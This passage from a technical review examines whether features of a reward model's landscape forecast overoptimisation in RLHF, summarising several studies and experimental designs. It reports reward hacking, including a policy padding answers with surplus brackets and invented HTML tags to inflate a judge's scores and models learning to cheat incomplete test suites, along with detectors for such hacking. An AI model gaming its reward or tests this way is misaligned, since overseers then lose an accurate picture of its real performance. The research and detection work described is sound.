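Razin and colleagues ask how long policy-gradient training takes to raise a reward by some amount γ. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. If V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts, the time is at least

t ≥ (1 − e^(−γ/9)) / (8M²B²) · V^(−1/3)

where M is the maximum response length in tokens and B is the greatest sensitivity of the policy's token scores to its weights during the run. The formula stays the same with a KL penalty of any ordinary strength. It also applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward, whatever the proxy's accuracy.

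The proof starts from the fact that low variance makes the gradient small. The higher derivatives are also small, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training begins, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

The minimum time doubles when V falls by a factor of eight and grows tenfold when V falls by a factor of 1,000. Among the five conventionally trained proxies that Razin and colleagues compared, the highest variance was about twice the lowest, so their minimum times would differ by only 26% if the constants were equal. Actual times can differ by more. For example, if a policy chooses between two responses and has a separate adjustable score for each, the time is inversely proportional to the difference in reward, and therefore inversely proportional to V^(1/2).

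The formula is useful for comparing proxies but not for estimating how long a run will take. For responses of 100 tokens, with B = 1 and γ = 0.1, the constant in front of V^(−1/3) is about 0.00000014, far too small to rule out a fast run. B could also grow during training and offset a low variance. Razin and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice, citing the strong correlation between variance and reward gains in their experiments.

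A companion theorem shows that a proxy's accuracy guarantees little about how fast the gold reward rises. For any initial policy with a separate adjustable score for every response, there is a perfectly accurate proxy that makes the gold reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and another that makes it rise quickly with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, or 0.2% if there are 1,000. The accurate proxy is slow because it gives nearly the same score to all the likely responses, while the inaccurate one is fast because it scores a single good response far above the rest, even though it gets almost every other comparison wrong.

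### From speed to divergence

Suppose two proxies are identical except that one gives half the reward of the other. Without a KL penalty, halving the reward halves the policy gradient everywhere, so under the assumptions of Razin and colleagues the policy follows the same path at half the speed. If the gold reward peaks at step 600 with the original proxy, it is past its peak by step 1,000. With the halved proxy, the policy at step 1,000 is where the other was at step 500, so its gold reward is still rising. A researcher who compared the runs at step 1,000 would conclude that the halved proxy, which has lower reward variance, was safer. The two gold-reward curves would coincide if they were plotted against KL divergence instead of training steps.

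Variance therefore predicts how far a policy moves in a given number of steps, and the gap between proxy and gold reward usually grows as the policy moves. Variance should then correlate with the gap after a fixed number of steps, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the proxy. Most of that correlation should disappear when policies are compared at the same KL divergence.

Scale has less effect in real training. The Adam optimiser, which Ackermann and colleagues used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels any uniform rescaling of rewards. Variance can also be low for reasons other than scale, as when a proxy barely distinguishes the likely responses but gives extreme scores to a few unlikely ones. Training on such a proxy would be slow at first, but that would give little indication of what happens once the policy finds those responses.

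### Different landscapes with the same best-of-n outcome

Best-of-n provides a strict test of what landscape features can forecast because it depends only on how the proxy reward ranks responses. Applying any strictly increasing function to every proxy reward leaves the highest-scoring of n responses unchanged, so best-of-n makes the same choices and obtains the same gold reward. But the variance, gradient norm and sharpness of the proxy reward can all change.

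*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case.

If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, and the paper points out that increasing n then can't systematically lower the true reward. Adding a constant also doesn't change the landscape's shape, so a more informative example needs a function that transforms the scores nonlinearly.

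Suppose a policy gives four responses, A to D, with equal probability. The proxy's scores rise from A to D, but D has a low gold reward. Two other proxies rank the responses the same way, but one cubes the original scores and the other compresses the top of their range.

| | Gold reward | Original proxy | Cubed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
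| D | 1 | 3 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Reward variance | | 1.25 | 117.5 | 0.23 |
| Gradient norm | | 0.56 | 5.42 | 0.24 |
| Initial rate of change of gold reward in policy-gradient training | | +0.16 | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The last two rows assume a policy with one adjustable score per response. With all three proxies, the average gold reward is 1.75 for a single sample, 2.06 for best-of-2, 1.82 for best-of-4 and 1.29 for best-of-8. Overoptimisation begins after n = 2 in every case, although the variances differ by a factor of about 500. A forecast based on variance alone would wrongly predict a different result for each proxy.

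Normalisation doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the reference set contains equal numbers of A and B, all three proxies have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it leaves the 500-fold difference unchanged. Counting peaks and dips doesn't avoid the problem either, because a nonlinear transformation of the scores can reverse the order of two policies. Under the original proxy, a policy that always gives C has a higher expected reward than one that gives A or D with equal probability (2 against 1.5), but under the cubed proxy it has a lower one (8 against 13.5).

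Replacing each score with its rank among the initial policy's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, would make a feature immune to such changes. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) uses these ranks to define a training objective that no strictly increasing transformation can alter. But if no two responses tie, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12 for every proxy, so reward variance cannot distinguish one proxy from another. Sharpness and the gradient norm could still differ between proxies, since some rankings are easier than others for a policy to follow.

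Variance and best-of-n overoptimisation could still be correlated among the proxies that developers train. For example, too little preference data might both distort the ranking and change the spread of scores. The correlation would then depend on how the proxies were made, and might vanish for proxies made differently.

The argument also doesn't carry over to policy-gradient training, which uses the sizes of the rewards. In the table, the gold reward rises at first under the original proxy but falls immediately under the cubed proxy, because D's huge score raises the average above C's score, so training makes C less likely. The shape of the scores can therefore affect policy-gradient overoptimisation even when the ranking stays the same.

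### What determines the best-of-n curve

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the dependence on ranking exactly. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses whose proxy score is at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

the integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The gold reward can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and the position of that fall determines the n at which the gold reward starts to drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the gold curve has at most one peak or trough. Gui and colleagues show that the gold curve can't have more turning points than Q, but that Q can have several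 when it is averaged over easy and hard prompts.

Computing Q requires gold labels, but computing the landscape features does not. If the gold rewards in the table were 0, 1, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 2, 4 and 1, the original proxy would rank every response correctly and best-of-n would never overoptimise, yet the proxy's landscape would be unchanged. A feature computed only from the proxy and the policy can therefore forecast overoptimisation only if real proxies tend to make errors that also affect the landscape's shape. One possible reason to expect such errors is that the true reward may be smooth.

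Gui and colleagues used 13 reward models to score responses on five tasks with checkable answers, then tested which measurements predicted where limiting n would improve results on held-out prompts. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without gold labels, had an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence interval ran from 0.133 to 0.589, so there was no sign that the spread helped with prediction. Low accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. However, a limit improved results in only nine of 130 tests, eight of them on one coding benchmark, so low accuracy may have reflected a difficult task as much as a bad proxy.

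### Errors on rare responses

A proxy can also have errors that measurements at the initial policy are unlikely to detect. Suppose it gives its highest scores to a type of bad response that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-100 sampling draws such a response about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. A researcher who measures a feature on 4,000 responses has a one-in-three chance of seeing one. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a best-of-n curve measured up to a given n cannot rule out a fall at larger n.

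Policy-gradient training is less sensitive to these errors at first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, and proves that if the proxy is wrong only about sufficiently improbable responses, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the gold reward. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. In one example, where rewards are wrong by up to 2 points, the probability of those responses must be below about 1 in 2 million to keep the two policies within 1% of each other for one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 50 billion for two. The guarantee therefore covers short runs much better than long ones, where overoptimisation is most likely.

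Some errors in the proxy even help training. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that it is much more likely to produce than the best one. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score steers the policy away from it, and the gold reward can rise faster than if the policy were trained on the gold reward itself. So even if every sharp pair is an error, as in the theory of Ackermann and colleagues, the harm depends on which responses the errors affect and how likely the policy is to produce those responses, as well as on the number of errors.

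### Predictions that a test should separate

These arguments give three possible explanations for a correlation between a landscape feature and the proxy–gold gap. The explanations lead to different predictions depending on how the researcher optimises the policy and what is held fixed.

| Explanation | After a fixed number of steps | At a fixed KL budget | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness reflects proxy errors | Sharper proxies have larger gaps | Sharper proxies still have larger gaps | A correlation only if sharper proxies also rank worse |
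| Variance affects speed | High-variance proxies have larger gaps | Little or no difference | No difference |
| Ranking errors cause both | Features correlate with gaps | Features add nothing once ranking quality is known | Features add nothing once ranking quality is known |

"Ranking quality" here has to include the highest-scoring responses, since a proxy can have good overall accuracy and still fail at the top.

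Experimenters can separate the effect of the feature from that of the ranking by transforming a single proxy into copies that rank all responses identically but have different variances and gradients. If policy-gradient training at a fixed KL budget produces different gaps between proxy and gold reward for these copies, the shape of the scores matters independently of the ranking. If the gaps are the same, any correlation among ordinary proxies probably comes from the ranking. Best-of-n must give identical gold curves for all the copies, so any difference would mean there is a mistake in the experiment.

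The sharpness explanation is most likely to fail for proxies with smooth but systematic errors, such as a steady preference for longer answers, so these proxies are a good test of it. They should have few sharp pairs but large gaps from the gold reward. If a study included only proxies with erratic errors, sharpness could look like a good forecaster just because the study left out the smooth ones.

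## What have studies of landscape features found so far?

Most of the evidence on landscape features and overoptimisation comes from three studies. Razin and colleagues measured a feature before training and compared it across several proxies, as a forecast requires. Ackermann and colleagues, and separately Kim and Sim, instead tracked a feature during training, then tested whether flattening the landscape improved results.

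| Study | Feature | Time of measurement | Proxies compared | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Before training | Six in one experiment, four in another | Forecasting, mainly of early speed |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Gradient norm, sharpness in the weights | During training | One at a time | Monitoring, intervening |
| Kim and Sim | Sharpness in the response | During training | One at a time | Monitoring, intervening |

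### Reward variance and early progress

Razin and colleagues took about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that gives two ranked responses to each prompt. They used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and kept the rest for training policies. They relabelled every preference pair using ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model that served as the gold reward. The initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers.

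Five of their proxies started from that fine-tuned model and differed only in their training pairs. One was trained entirely on on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of responses sampled from the initial policy. The others used on-policy pairs for 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and UltraFeedback's own responses for the rest. The sixth proxy was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. It still ranks every pair correctly, but on those prompts it gives good and bad responses nearly the same score.

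| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy three times against each proxy, using RLOO with a KL penalty. At the end of the first epoch, reward variance correlated strongly with the gains in proxy reward (0.982) and gold reward (0.834). An epoch in their software covers only half the prompts, so the policy had seen each of about 4,100 prompts once by then.

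Accuracy was a much worse predictor of the gain in gold reward. Its correlation with the gain was −0.283 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's. The correlations were negative partly because the compressed gold reward had perfect accuracy but trained the policy slowly. In the first couple of epochs, training on a high-variance proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256.

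The design makes it hard to attribute the results to variance alone. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary proxies in the same order, because adding on-policy pairs raises both. Only the compressed gold reward separates the two, and it is an unusual proxy because the policy learns almost nothing from half of the prompts.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The last column of the table below gives the results for a combined score, the average of variance and accuracy.

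| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Combined score and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The correlation between variance and proxy gain mostly replicated, but the correlation between variance and gold gain was much weaker in every repetition. Each correlation is imprecise because it uses only six proxies, but all four were well below the original. In the last experiment, the five ordinary proxies had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little variation to correlate with gain. The combined score did better, but it requires gold labels to compute accuracy.

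These correlations all cover the first epoch, when gold reward was still rising. Over the full six epochs, gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on the proxies than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and in some cases it fell. Razin and colleagues found that the proxies most likely to cause reward hacking were those with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses but low accuracy on the policy's own. In the main experiment, the proxy trained without on-policy pairs best fits this description. It had the lowest variance of the five ordinary proxies, so high variance would have been a poor warning sign of reward hacking in that experiment.

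They also plotted reward against KL divergence. At the same gold reward, the policy trained on the compressed gold reward had moved much less from its starting point than policies trained on less accurate proxies. Its gold reward rose slowly per training step but efficiently per nat of KL divergence. This fits the argument that reward variance determines how fast a policy improves but is a poor guide to how much gold reward it gains per nat.

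### Variance and the gap among public reward models

A less prominent experiment in the same paper comes closer to a forecast of the proxy–gold gap. Razin and colleagues took four publicly available reward models and used each to train six initial policies with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They put all the rewards on a common scale and reported the gains in proxy and gold reward after two epochs, or one pass over the prompts. The difference between the two gains is the gap that has opened since the start of training. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B:

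| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 | 0.191 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.121 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 | 0.253 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 | 0.489 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, the lowest accuracy and the widest gap for all six policies. The correlation between variance and the gap, calculated from the published averages, ranges from 0.45 to 0.92 across the policies. The correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward ranges from −0.56 to 0.23, so variance didn't predict which of these proxies would improve the policy most.

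The positive correlations between variance and the gap only weakly support a forecast. Each correlation is based on four proxies, and RM-Gemma-2B strongly influences all of the correlations. In the table, the last three proxies have nearly equal variances, but the widest of their gaps is four times the narrowest. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlates with the gap about as strongly, with coefficients from −0.56 to −0.93. The comparison also uses an equal number of steps for each proxy, so high-variance proxies should show wider gaps simply because they move the policy faster. Gold reward ended above its starting level in all 24 combinations, so these runs can't show which proxies would have caused the worst decline.

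Results with GRPO suggest that accuracy matters more here than variance. GRPO's normalisation cancels much of the effect of variance on training speed. When Razin and colleagues retrained three of the policies with GRPO, RM-Gemma-2B still produced the widest gap in all three cases.

Variance also shows opposite patterns in the two sets of proxies. The public model with the highest variance had the widest gap, but among the five proxies that Razin and colleagues trained for Pythia-2.8B, the clearest candidate for reward hacking had the lowest variance. A rule fitted to one set could therefore rank the other set in reverse order.

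The best-of-n study by Gui and colleagues comes closest to a direct null result. In that study, the spread of the highest scores was no better than chance at predicting which proxies needed a limit on n.

### Gradient norms and sharpness during training

Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and about 278,000 preference pairs to train the proxy. They used GRPO with "reference resets", which replace the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy, by default every 200 steps.

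At the start of each cycle, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, along with sharpness and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current responses. The proxy therefore got better at ranking those responses as the policy settled into flatter regions, as the theory about sharp maxima predicts.

The evidence comes from one run, but the pattern repeats after each reset, which makes it stronger evidence than a single upward or downward trend. The reset may still drive all three measurements. It loosens the constraint on the policy, which then moves quickly towards unfamiliar responses. That shift alone could raise the gradient norm and make the proxy less accurate for a while, without either causing the other. A lower Bradley–Terry loss also doesn't guarantee a smaller proxy–gold gap.

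Another example is the mathematics experiment with a language-model judge, in which a half-billion-parameter policy answered problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with access to the correct solution scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the policy learned to inflate its scores with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm rose as this began.

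The rise would have given a developer little warning, because it coincided with the hacking. In the summarisation run, the gradient norm jumped after every reset, but the final policy was better than one trained without resets. An alarm with a fixed threshold might have stopped that run because of a false alarm.

### Why checkpoints from one run can mislead

Of the three studies, only Kim and Sim's reports correlations between sharpness and quality. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to maximise the score of HPSv2, a reward model for images. During training they measured the sharpness of HPSv2 around the generated images and scored the images with two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so the images tended to score worse as HPSv2 became sharper around them.

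A correlation like this can arise between two quantities that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose sharpness tends to rise during training for one reason, while image quality tends to fall for another. If each follows a roughly straight line with independent noise, then

corr(sharpness, quality) = corr(sharpness, step) × corr(quality, step)

If sharpness has a correlation of 0.90 with the training step, quality has one of −0.89, and the two are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them is −0.80, almost exactly the figure for PickScore. In that case, the step count would be just as informative about quality as sharpness is.

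This can happen even when the quantities have no steady trend. Two independent random walks, which drift up and down by chance, often have a sizeable correlation over the same period. Across many such pairs, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.49.

Collecting more checkpoints adds limited information because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. If both series have a correlation of 0.95 between one checkpoint and the next, 100 checkpoints carry roughly as much information about their relationship as five independent observations. A significance test that treats all 100 as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

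Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that, late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the responses for a prompt because the policy's responses have become more alike. Reward variance, another landscape feature, can therefore fall during a run whether or not the policy is exploiting the proxy, and it will correlate with anything else that changes over the same period.

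Researchers can partly correct for these trends by predicting both sharpness and quality from the step count and KL divergence, then correlating the residuals. In the example above, the remaining correlation would be zero. Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints has a similar effect, though measurement noise then makes up more of each value. Neither method removes complex nonlinear trends well.

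A comparison across runs is more convincing. With twenty proxies, a researcher could measure sharpness at step 500 in every run and test whether it predicts gold reward at step 1,000. Because every run is measured at the same steps, elapsed training time can't produce the correlation, although differences in how far the policies have moved still could.

Kim and Sim also had no direct measure of human preference during training. PickScore and ImageReward, like HPSv2, only approximate people's judgements of images. If all three reward models overrated the same kind of image, training could exploit that shared mistake while the PickScore and ImageReward scores kept rising. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the comparison is meaningful only if the models have different weaknesses. Their correlations therefore show that sharpness accompanied growing disagreement between reward models. That disagreement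 is a useful sign of overoptimisation but could miss part of it.

### Other warning signs during training

Studies of signals other than landscape features show how to extend a monitoring claim. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the models could cheat. In their main experiment, the share of tests passed rose to 0.86 in the incomplete set, but in the complete set it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

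At successive checkpoints, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Two other language models graded its answers. High grades predicted when the model would start cheating regularly and how much it would cheat, even at checkpoints where it still cheated rarely. The grades therefore add information beyond the current rate of cheating, which makes this result more informative than a correlation between simultaneous measurements. The signal develops during training, so it supports monitoring rather than a forecast from step zero. Beigi and colleagues also trained models with the loopholes closed and with random rewards, which is important because a warning sign should stay low when there is nothing to exploit.

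In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used gradients to detect hacking in individual responses. For each response, they computed how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely, then compressed this change into a short list of numbers. They grouped the lists into two clusters and inspected 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the hacks.

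On a set of logic problems, this method had an F1 score of about 80%. An earlier method that cuts the model's reasoning short scored about 60%, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 40%. F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. On a mathematics task, this method worked from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20.

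These results don't support using the gradient norm as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length, so their detector uses only the gradient's direction. Their gradient is also based on the probability of one response and doesn't involve the reward, so it isn't the slope of the reward landscape.

### What flattening the landscape achieved

The evidence is strongest for intervening on landscape features. Ackermann and colleagues compared their gradient penalty with a KL penalty and with no regularisation, using both an exact answer checker and the language-model judge. The table gives true accuracy on GSM8K.

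| | 0.5B policy, exact checker | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, exact checker | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Overoptimisation was most severe in the larger policy, which lost almost all of its original ability when trained against the judge without regularisation. With the gradient penalty, it came within about eight points of the result with an exact checker. The smaller policy's averages come from three random seeds, and the difference between 20.7% and 41.0% is several times the spread between seeds.

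The gradient penalty also helped with the exact checker, so some of its benefit does not depend on the judge being fallible. For the smaller policy, it added about 4 points with the checker, compared with 20 under the judge. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain with the checker to the unregularised policy misdirecting its effort towards the marks that the reward included for formatting. The methods also used different learning rates. The researchers tried the higher rate without regularisation too, but it helped only with the gradient penalty.

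Results on more open-ended tasks were positive but less dramatic. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained to follow instructions had a win rate against reference answers of 44.2% without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. Reference resets, which Ackermann and colleagues regard as an indirect way to reach flatter regions, raised Pythia-1B's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. But for one of the four policies they tested, resets made no real difference (82.5% without and 82.0% with).

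Another test, which varied the penalty's strength on the summarisation task, bears more directly on why the penalty works. Stronger penalties gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses, and the strongest brought the loss below its initial value, which neither resets nor a KL penalty did. This is good evidence that the penalty steers the policy towards responses that the proxy ranks accurately.

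It is less clear that flatness itself is responsible. Computing the penalty properly requires new responses from a slightly altered policy, but Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones to save time. When they compared the two versions on one random seed, the shortcut reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, against 53.0% for the version closer to the theory. They attribute the gap to the extra noise from fresh sampling. That may be right, but the shortcut may instead help for a reason the theory doesn't cover.

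Kim and Sim flattened the reward in a different way, by training on the score of a slightly worsened image or of an image generated with slightly worsened weights. The benefit was largest with a fine-tuning method called AlignProp. On one benchmark, ordinary AlignProp raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a typical sign of reward hacking. With flattening, PickScore rose to 21.53 and HPSv2 to 32.02. Because HPSv2 was the training reward, better optimisation must account for part of the benefit, alongside any reduction in overoptimisation.

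Perturbing only the images raised AlignProp's ImageReward score from 0.032 to 0.453, perturbing only the weights raised it to 0.511, and perturbing both raised it to 0.528. The two kinds of flattening therefore have largely overlapping benefits here, although they act on different surfaces. Gains on larger image generators were much smaller. Stable Diffusion 3 had a PickScore of 22.40 on the same benchmark before fine-tuning, 22.37 after fine-tuning with the ReFL method, and 22.41 when perturbation was added to ReFL.

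Flattening may also work partly by limiting how much the generator changes. Kim and Sim used FID, a standard statistic for comparing two sets of images, to measure how far the fine-tuned generator's images were from the original generator's. Flattening cut this distance from 76 to 49 with ReFL but slightly increased it, from 89 to 93, with another method, DRTune. A smaller change in the generator could therefore explain some of the improvement with ReFL, but not with DRTune. A study with 17 human raters supported flattening, though Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions.

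### Why a successful intervention is not a forecast

None of these comparisons could have shown whether the initial landscape forecasts overoptimisation. In the GSM8K experiment with the judge, all three runs of a given size began with the same policy and proxy, so the initial sharpness, gradient norm and variance of the proxy reward were identical. The larger policy's final true accuracy still ranged from 1.9% to 67.8%, and no measurement of the shared starting point could explain that difference.

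To test a forecast, Ackermann and colleagues would have had to hold the training method fixed and vary the reward model. One of their experiments partly did this by repeating the whole process three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a new initial policy and reward model each time. The gradient penalty had its clearest advantage when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the strongest one. But they compared the outcomes with the reward models' accuracy, not with the initial landscape, and three cases would be too few to establish a relationship.

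The training recipe can also change the outcome without new regularisation. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to search for better ways to schedule the same set of coding tasks, and found some schedules that let training run 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The initial policy, the reward and the set of tasks didn't change, so a landscape feature averaged over those tasks would have had the same value for every schedule. A measurement at θ₀ can therefore, at best, forecast overoptimisation for one specified training recipe.

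## How is a synthetic gold reward set up, and what does it leave out?

Testing a forecast on perhaps twenty proxies takes far more judgements than people can provide, so nearly every experiment replaces human judges with a model or a computer program. The standard design, from Gao and colleagues, measures how far a proxy departs from a stand-in for human judgement, which can also be wrong.

### Building the gold reward and the proxies

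For the gold model, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. Their initial policy, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, produced pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they used the gold model's scores to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They held out 10% of these comparisons to measure the proxies' loss and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Two smaller proxies did little better than chance, so the researchers excluded them. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time and scored its responses with both that proxy and the gold model.

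The held-out comparisons, like the training ones, use responses from the initial policy, so a low loss on them doesn't guarantee that the proxy will be accurate on the responses the policy later learns to give.

To put the gold and proxy scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also corrected the proxies' overconfidence, which can arise because the training labels record only which response won. For example, if two responses' gold scores differ by 1 point, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, but a proxy might learn to separate them by 3 points, which implies 95%. The correction multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that made its probabilities match the gold model's as closely as possible on a validation set. If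 this pair were typical, the constant would be about one third.

In a forecasting experiment, these recalibrated scores are suitable for computing the proxy–gold gap but not landscape features. The constant depends on how well the proxy agrees with the gold model, and is close to zero for a proxy that ranks pairs at random. Reward variance computed after recalibration would therefore contain information from the gold labels, which a forecaster isn't supposed to have.

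### Labels with and without noise

Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels, which always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They also tried sampling each label using the Bradley–Terry probability, but the results were noisier. With sampled labels, the lower-scoring response wins about 45% of the time if the scores differ by 0.2 points, and about 5% of the time if they differ by 3.

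Deterministic labels are more consistent than human ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. They repeated the set-up with open models and made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Unlike sampling labels, flipping them this way adds as much noise to obvious comparisons as to close ones.

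The choice of labels can determine whether overoptimisation appears. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained and evaluated policies with three sources of preferences. Overoptimisation occurred with human labels, and with labels from 13 simulated annotators whose answers the researchers flipped 25% of the time. It did not occur with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than human ones, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to exploit.

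Overoptimisation doesn't require label noise, since Gao and colleagues observed it with deterministic labels. Deterministic labels also make the results easier to interpret, because the proxy's errors can't come from mislabelled pairs. But a pilot study should confirm that gold reward falls for some of the proxies, because otherwise there is no overoptimisation to forecast.

### Why the gold model is usually larger

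With enough data, a proxy with the same architecture and starting weights as the gold model could learn to reproduce the gold scores almost exactly. Real reward models can't do this with human preferences, which Coste and colleagues describe as too complex for a finite network to capture. Training a small proxy to imitate a large gold model preserves some of that difficulty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this setup as a simulation of a large proxy imitating a much larger "human" reward model.

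This requirement becomes harder to meet as policies grow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward for policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, with proxies the same size as the policies. For policies and proxies of about 3 billion parameters, the researchers switched to GPT-4.1 Nano because they needed a more capable gold model. Each choice is reasonable within its own experiment, but any difference between the small and large policies could be due to the change of gold reward.

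Using a larger reward model as the gold standard also only partly reproduces the difference between human judges and reward models. People can look up a fact or run code, but a larger reward model still scores only the text it is given.

### Reward models, checkers and simulators

Later studies have mostly used open reward models as the gold reward, ranging from about 7 billion parameters to the 70 billion used by Aouad and colleagues. These models can give any response a graded score. Prompted language models such as GPT-4.1 Nano can be more capable, but researchers usually use them to choose the better of two responses. The win rate can show that quality is falling, but it isn't on the same scale as the proxy reward, so researchers can't simply subtract one from the other. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also uses a gold model that gives a short verdict instead of a score,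 and it leaves out the model's reasoning to save computation.

An exact checker compares the final answer with a known solution. It makes few mistakes about correctness, but average accuracy can still hide a decline on some questions. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an exact checker as the reward. Without regularisation, accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Both changes are small.

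In robotics, a simulator can supply the gold reward because it records where every object is. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to study reward models that judge a robot from camera images.

| Gold reward | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open reward model | Graded scores for any response | Has errors, which the proxy may share |
| Prompted language model | Can be more capable | Usually gives verdicts, not scores |
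| Exact checker | Reliable about the final answer | Only works for checkable tasks |
| Simulator state | Records what physically happened | Researchers must decide which outcomes matter |

### When success and failure rise together

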